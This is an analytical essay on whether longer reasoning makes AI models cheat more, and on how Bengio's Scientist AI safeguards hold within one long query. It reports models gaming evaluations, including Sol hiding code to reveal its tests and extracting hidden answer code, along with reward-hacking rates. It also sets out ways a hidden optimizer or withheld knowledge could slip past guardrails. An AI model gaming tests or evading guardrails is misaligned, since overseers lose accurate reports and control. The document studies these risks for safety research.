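One example is GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) introduced in June as the company's new flagship. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, tried to measure Sol's time horizon, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR found that Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

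| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. It also thinks the prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. METR finds cheating this overt partly reassuring because it suggests OpenAI would also notice more serious misbehaviour. If future models cheated much less, METR would worry that training had taught them to avoid detection.

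Sol combines long reasoning with reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from its cheating which of the two is responsible. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two DeepSeek models that share their architecture and pre-training data. V3, which learned mainly from worked examples after pre-training, exploited flaws in the tasks 0.6% of the time, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement learning. But R1-Zero also reasons at greater length, and the paper's analysis includes the caveat that the models differ in their whole post-training process.

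Comparing one model before and after reinforcement learning is more informative. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Qwen3-8B's rate of reward hacking was 0.03 after learning from examples and 0.17 after reinforcement learning. Reward hacking also carried over to programming problems outside the training task, where 5–40% of the solutions that passed the visible tests, depending on the model, showed signs of an exploit. But reinforcement learning may also have changed how long the model reasoned, so this comparison may not fully separate the effect of training from that of compute.

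The opposite comparison keeps the trained model fixed and varies how much it reasons. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested six models this way and found that all exploited their environments more often at high reasoning effort than at low effort. The difference was small, and for three models it was within the margin of error. Each model also cheated less at higher effort in at least one environment. In a simulated sales task, for example, extra reasoning made Claude models cheat less but made o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheat more.

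An effort setting doesn't always change the amount of reasoning. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 with budgets of 4,000 and 32,000 tokens per request. The model used a median of 18,600 reasoning tokens to write a first program with the small budget and 17,800 with the large one. Single requests rarely came near either limit, so the larger budget made no difference.

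These results suggest that training affects cheating more than reasoning length does. Cheating rose 23-fold between the DeepSeek models but only slightly when a given model reasoned for longer. This conclusion is tentative because the figures come from different tests and the models that reasoned for longer had probably all had outcome training already. More reasoning might have a different effect in a model without that training.

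None of these studies varies reasoning length and outcome rewards independently. A clean experiment would train one copy of a base model with outcome rewards and another on chains sampled from a posterior, then run both at several reasoning lengths and count how often they cheat. Karan and Du come close to this design by comparing a training-free method with reinforcement learning on the same base models, but they measure only accuracy and similar scores.

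### Do longer chains make errors more consistent?

If long reasoning strengthened a hidden objective, we would expect a model's errors to point in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, test this by asking models the same question many times and splitting their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much the answers differ from each other. The share of the error that comes from variance is called error-incoherence. Suppose the correct probability is 1. A model that always says 0.2 has an error of 0.64, all from bias, so its incoherence is zero. A model that says 0 half the time and 1 the other half has an error of 0.5, half of it from variance. (Hägele and colleagues mainly use a version based on KL divergence, which gives similar results.)

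Errors were more incoherent on questions where models reasoned for longer. Those questions may simply have been harder, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. Answers with longer than usual reasoning had clearly more incoherent errors, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones. But when the researchers gave the models larger reasoning budgets, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers controlled the budget but not the natural variation in reasoning length, so the results don't show that extra compute causes incoherence. A model may reason for longer because it is already going back and forth between answers.

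In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate an optimizer that steps towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned the correct target faster than they learned to approach it reliably. They learned from examples, without any outcome reward.

The findings make it less likely that long reasoning in current models usually follows a stable hidden goal. They are much weaker evidence about cheating, because Hägele and colleagues chose tasks whose scoring they believed matched what people wanted. If training rewards the wrong thing, the researchers expect bias, such as reliably looking for hidden tests, to dominate as models improve.

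Incoherence is also less reassuring in a system that averages over many chains. Suppose a model assigns the correct answer a probability of 1 in 80% of its chains and 0 in the rest. Its average is 0.8, so its squared bias is 0.04 and its variance is 0.16. Variance, the incoherent part, therefore makes up 80% of the error. Averaging 16 independent chains reduces the variance to 0.01 but leaves the bias unchanged, so the total error falls from 0.2 to 0.05, and 80% of the remaining error is bias.

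## Does the Scientist AI safety argument hold when the system reasons at answer time?

Scientist AI would also average over several lines of reasoning, so a bias that they all share would remain in its answers. The 2025 proposal seems to encourage reasoning in one way and restrict it in another. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the inference machine variable time to generate explanations, arguments and proofs before it answers, which they compare to AlphaGo's tree search and to chains of thought. But they also forbid any memory that lasts from one query to the next, because an agent typically relies on lasting state to track its goals and situation.

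The two parts of the design are compatible, since the ban on carrying state from one query to the next still lets a network carry state forward within a query. But the ban doesn't limit how long a query can take, so a system that works on one question for an hour has, for that hour, the kind of memory it lacks between questions.

One proposed use of the extra time is to revise the network's probabilities when a prompt seems to exploit a weakness in the network, using explanations and synthetic examples that the system generates itself. A stateless system would have to discard the revision after each answer, because otherwise later answers would depend on earlier queries.

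### One query, step by step

Bengio and colleagues (2026) specify the form that deliberation takes. The Predictor Q takes a context x and a statement y and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true. Its target is Pₙ, the posterior given a fixed dataset of n observations. Most of these observations record who said what, so they are evidence that someone made a claim, not that the claim is true.

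The Predictor can answer directly, or the Explainer can first propose a few statements that bear on the question. The Predictor then supplies their probabilities, and the system averages over them. When a query involves someone's claim, the Explainer has to include the statement that the claim is true.

Suppose an inspector wrote in May that a main cable of a bridge is corroded, and the question is whether the bridge will close this winter. (All the numbers here are invented.) The Predictor's direct answer is 0.30. The Explainer then proposes a single statement, that the cable is corroded. The Predictor gives this a probability of 0.6, and it gives closure a probability of 0.7 if the cable is corroded and 0.1 if it isn't. The average is

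0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46.

A second set of statements adds that crews can repair a corroded cable without stopping traffic. The Predictor considers this as likely as not, and puts closure at 0.4 if they can and 0.9 if they can't. This set gives

0.6 × (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.43.

The system returns the average of the two sets, 0.445. With many statements the sums become too long, so the system samples truth values from the Predictor instead. Each sample from the second set contributes 0.4, 0.9 or 0.1. The typical error of the average is about 0.03 after 100 samples and 0.003 after 10,000.

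The figures 0.30, 0.46 and 0.43 can't all be right. If the Predictor's probabilities were fully consistent, the direct answer and every set of statements would give the same number. Apart from sampling error, the Explainer can therefore influence an answer only to the extent that the Predictor is inconsistent, and training penalizes such inconsistencies.

### Training that ignores consequences

The main safeguard in the 2026 paper is consequence-invariant training. Its basic rule is that training must never reward, rank or select a Predictor because of what its published answers cause. The rule also bars developers from keeping whichever version of the network made the most accurate forecasts after release. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, contrasts this with training an assistant to please its users, which makes the effects of its outputs part of its goal.

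The Predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers. In the earlier example, a bank fails with probability 0.9 after a published warning and 0.3 after a reassuring forecast. The system should publish a probability q that remains correct once people have read it:

q = Q(bank fails | the system publishes q).

Both 0.9 and 0.3 satisfy this equation. The scaffold, Bengio and colleagues' term for the ordinary code outside the Predictor, chooses between them using written criteria that people can audit. It could choose 0.3 because fewer people would lose their savings. The choice still affects the world, but it follows from those criteria rather than from a hidden objective in the network's weights.

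A stricter version of the rule requires training to treat equally probable futures alike. The paper illustrates this with a marker that moves one step left or right at a time. If the system publishes a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 that the marker will move right, the marker moves right with that probability. A Predictor that favoured position 5 could publish 3/4 whenever the marker was to the left of 5 and 1/4 whenever it was to the right. The marker would drift to 5, and every forecast would be calibrated.

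In this example, each future is as probable as its mirror image. A Predictor that treated mirror-image futures alike and pushed the marker right from position 3 would have to push it left from −3, so it couldn't steer the marker to 5 from both positions. The paper acknowledges that it could still steer the marker to 0, which is its own mirror image. The rule also applies to the training process, not to the finished Predictor, whose errors will probably favour some futures over others.

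Both versions of the rule concern what training rewards, so they don't depend on how long the system reasons before it answers.

### What the safety bound covers

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the log-odds of a harm the designers have specified. If the increase reaches a threshold, the system withholds the answer. Suppose the harm is a bank run, which has a probability of 0.01 if the system withholds its forecast and 0.02 if it publishes it. The log-odds rise by 0.70, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 blocks the forecast.

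Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if its answers, taken together, raise the log-odds of the harm by more than an agreed amount despite this guardrail. Their main theorem limits the probability that training produces one:

νₜ(D) ≤ C × R,

where D is the set of dangerous Predictors and νₜ(D) is the probability that training has produced one of them after t steps. To define R, imagine sorting randomly initialized Predictors into groups with nearly the same training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a group. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

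The proof is short. In each group, the initial dangerous share is at most R and training multiplies it by at most C, so the share after training is at most C times R. Averaging over the groups preserves this limit. Showing that C and R are small is harder. If R were one in a thousand and C were 1,000, the limit would be 100%, which rules nothing out. The authors concede that neither number can be computed in practice, and that finding many dangerous Predictors could refute a small R but finding none could not confirm it.

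In the Scientist AI safety argument, R is expected to be small because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes, and C is expected to be small because nothing in training points towards those mistakes. Neither reason relies on limited compute. The theorem also applies to the full prediction, including any averaging over the Explainer's statements, so deliberating for a long time doesn't violate its assumptions.

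However, changing the amount of deliberation changes which system the bound covers. A network that averages over 10 sets of statements can give different answers from the same network averaging over 10,000, so the two count as different Predictors with different losses. If a developer trains the system with 10 sets and later deploys it with 10,000, the bound for the 10-set Predictor doesn't apply to the deployed one.

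The paper's simpler fallback argument is that, with enough training compute, the Predictor approaches the correct posterior, and its guarded answers become as safe as those of the posterior itself. This argument requires the guardrail to work well over a whole series of answers, even when the probabilities are right. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of a harm by 0.05 and the effects added up, a threshold of 0.5 would block none of them, but the harm's probability would rise from 0.01% to about 1.5%. Bengio and colleagues separately assume that the guardrail is adequate, and designers have to check that assumption.

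### Could a hidden optimizer survive deliberation?

Training might still produce a mesa-optimizer. Bengio and colleagues reply that a mesa-optimizer would either show up in the system's explanations or have to make coordinated errors, which are rare and raise the training loss.

The bridge example shows why deliberation could help expose a hidden objective. Such an objective could distort a single number much more easily than a chain of statements whose probabilities have to fit together. To push the final answer down to 0.1, the network would have to lower the probability that the cable is corroded, or that corrosion leads to closure. Those probabilities also affect forecasts about ferry traffic, toll revenue and the city's repair budget. The network would have to distort these forecasts too or become inconsistent, and training penalizes both.

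But the network may also represent things that it can't express as statements. The authors concede that this leaves part of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report what it internally represents, unsolved. According to the summary of a talk by Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie.

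Withholding information may be enough to defeat a guardrail. Suppose the network's internal state reflects how depositors will react to the bank forecast, but no statement about them reaches the calculation. The Predictor then estimates the probability of a run after publication as 0.012 instead of 0.02. The estimated increase in log-odds falls from 0.70 to 0.18, so the guardrail lets the forecast through. This error also wouldn't count as a confident falsehood, because the paper's definition covers an underestimate only if it is less than half the correct posterior.

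The reply also assumes that the extra reasoning is expressed in statements. If the Predictor instead looped its hidden state a hundred times before giving each probability, it would still be stateless as long as it reset between queries, and the theorem would still cover it in principle. But an optimizer inside the loop could do much more computation without expressing any of it in a statement, so the reply would have to rely on coordinated errors being rare.

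### When thousands of errors share one cause

To show how rare such errors might be, the paper considers a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Harming 100 users might require the guardrail to misjudge 100 messages to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be

0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

The paper presents this only as an illustration and notes that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the same Predictor and Explainer produce all 10,000 judgments, and the paper doesn't work through what happens if the mistakes have a common cause. The numbers in the rest of this argument are also invented.

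Suppose the Explainer never proposes the statement that the user is becoming dependent on the chatbot, perhaps because such statements rarely helped to explain the training data. If one Explainer in 1,000 has this flaw, and the flaw leads to the full pattern of mistakes half the time, then at least one system in 2,000 is dangerous. Longer deliberation wouldn't help much, because every set of statements from the same Explainer would omit this one.

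A fully consistent Predictor would account for the risk of dependence even if the Explainer's output omitted it. The omission is harmful only if the Predictor's quick estimate also misses the risk, which is plausible because the main reason for having an Explainer is that quick estimates miss things. Designers could reduce the danger by training several Explainers separately, or by requiring every safety check to include a fixed list of statements about possible harms.

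The paper's appendix makes the rarity argument geometrically, treating a Predictor's errors as a direction in a space with roughly one dimension for each query. In the simplest case, all directions are equally likely. Suppose that the harmful pattern spans two of these dimensions, and that a Predictor is dangerous if at least 20% of its squared error lies in them. With d dimensions, the share of Predictors that are dangerous is exactly 0.8^((d − 2)/2).

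| Independent dimensions of error | Share of dangerous Predictors |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10^−484 |
| 100 | About 1 in 56,000 |
| 10 | 41% |

(The paper's own formula for an upper limit reverses two terms. For 100 dimensions it gives about 1 in 3 million, which is lower than the exact share. In the correct order, the terms give a valid limit of about 1 in 2,100.)

If the Explainer's habits cause correlated errors across thousands of queries, there may be far fewer independent dimensions than queries. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem, that harmful errors can become much less rare if they lie along directions in which networks can vary a lot with little effect on the training loss.

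A learned search could also be a common cause of many mistakes. Specifying 10,000 mistakes separately, each with a probability of 1%, takes about 66,000 bits. A network that already searches, for example to predict what people will plan, could produce them all with only an objective and a connection from the search to its answers. If these took 200 bits, the share of dangerous networks might be around 2^−200, or 10^−60, but if they took 30 bits, it would be about one in a billion.

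Training might also make search more common because search improves predictions. This could raise C even though nothing in training rewards harm. The paper predicts that such effects will be limited. To test for them, it suggests comparing networks with similar losses and checking whether properties that influence training, such as gradient size, predict which ones belong to a stand-in for the dangerous set.

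None of this shows that dangerous Predictors are common. The design requires a minimum share of training to be on the safety queries, and a misdirected search would have to persist through that training. But counting possible answers can't show that such Predictors are rare, because a short mechanism can produce a very long list of errors.

### How consistent is deliberation in current models?

Nobody has published results from a full Scientist AI, but *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested existing language models on the kind of consistency it needs. Each model read a short set of records, such as an inspection log, and estimated the probability of an event. In separate calls, it estimated the probability of each possible hidden cause and of the event given each cause. Potash then compared the direct answer with the average over causes, as in the bridge example.

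| Model | Average gap (log-odds) | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 1,100 |

Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The two most consistent models used the least reasoning, and a model wasn't more consistent when it happened to reason longer about the same question. But in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), models broke Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning, and reasoning closed most of the gap. The results are compatible because Potash gave every model at least some time to reason, and a little reasoning may bring most of the benefit.

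The gaps were largest when an event depended on several linked claims and the records described probabilities only in words. On these questions, Claude Haiku 5.5 had an average gap of 0.80, enough to move a probability from 50% to 69%. An Explainer that chose its statements badly or with a bias could change such an answer a lot.

Averaging over causes didn't always improve the answer. Where Gemini's direct answer and its average over causes differed widely, the average was closer to the truth in 64% of cases. For Haiku and DeepSeek, the direct answer had the smaller mean error in such cases. These models never had Scientist AI's training, which penalizes inconsistency, and the main comparison covers only 90 questions per model.

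The gap between a system's direct and averaged estimates could still serve as a warning sign, because anyone can calculate it without knowing the correct answer. In all seven models, larger gaps went with larger errors (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). A deliberating system could withhold its answer when the two estimates disagree, but this wouldn't detect a bias that affects both in the same way.

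### Which safeguards hold within one long query?

Statelessness doesn't limit planning within a query, and how much this matters depends on how the system uses its time. If it draws 1,000 separate sets of ten statements, no line of reasoning is longer than ten statements, and nothing passes from one set to another. If it builds a single chain of 10,000 statements, early statements can influence all the later ones. Designers who want better estimates can therefore draw more sets and cap the length of each, although some proofs and derivations will need long chains.

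| Safeguard | Does it hold during one long query? |
|---|---|
| Statelessness | No, it applies only between queries |
| Consequence-invariant training | Yes, unless the system learns from the effects of its actions while it deliberates |
| Penalty on inconsistent probabilities | Yes, but only as far as training taught the Predictor to be consistent on such statements |
| Readable statements | Yes, if the extra steps go through the Explainer and not through a hidden loop |
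| Guardrail | Only when the system releases an answer, unless the scaffold also checks the steps before it |

The guardrail's timing matters most if the system can use tools while it deliberates. Running a program or contacting an outside service can affect the world before there is an answer to check. Bengio and colleagues would allow tool calls only if they reduce the error on the current query, and would train any network that selects them to improve predictions, not to produce particular effects. The 2025 proposal also includes a guardrail for experiments, to keep the system from recommending dangerous ones.

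There will be pressure to allow more than this. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about the 2025 proposal, argues that science works best when a system actively seeks out information, and that a system can't learn cause and effect from passive data without assumptions. It adds that an honest answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include building an AI agent to do it. The 2025 paper warns that asking for plans could bring back some risks of agents, because sampling high-probability plans may resemble maximizing a reward.

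Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for a podcast, reports that Bengio now believes the same predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The 2025 paper describes the basic method, which is to feed the system's answers and new observations into its next query. The weights could stay fixed and training could still be independent of the consequences of the system's answers, but statelessness would no longer stop a plan from continuing across queries. The guardrail would have to evaluate each action as part of a longer plan, using probabilities from the same Predictor.
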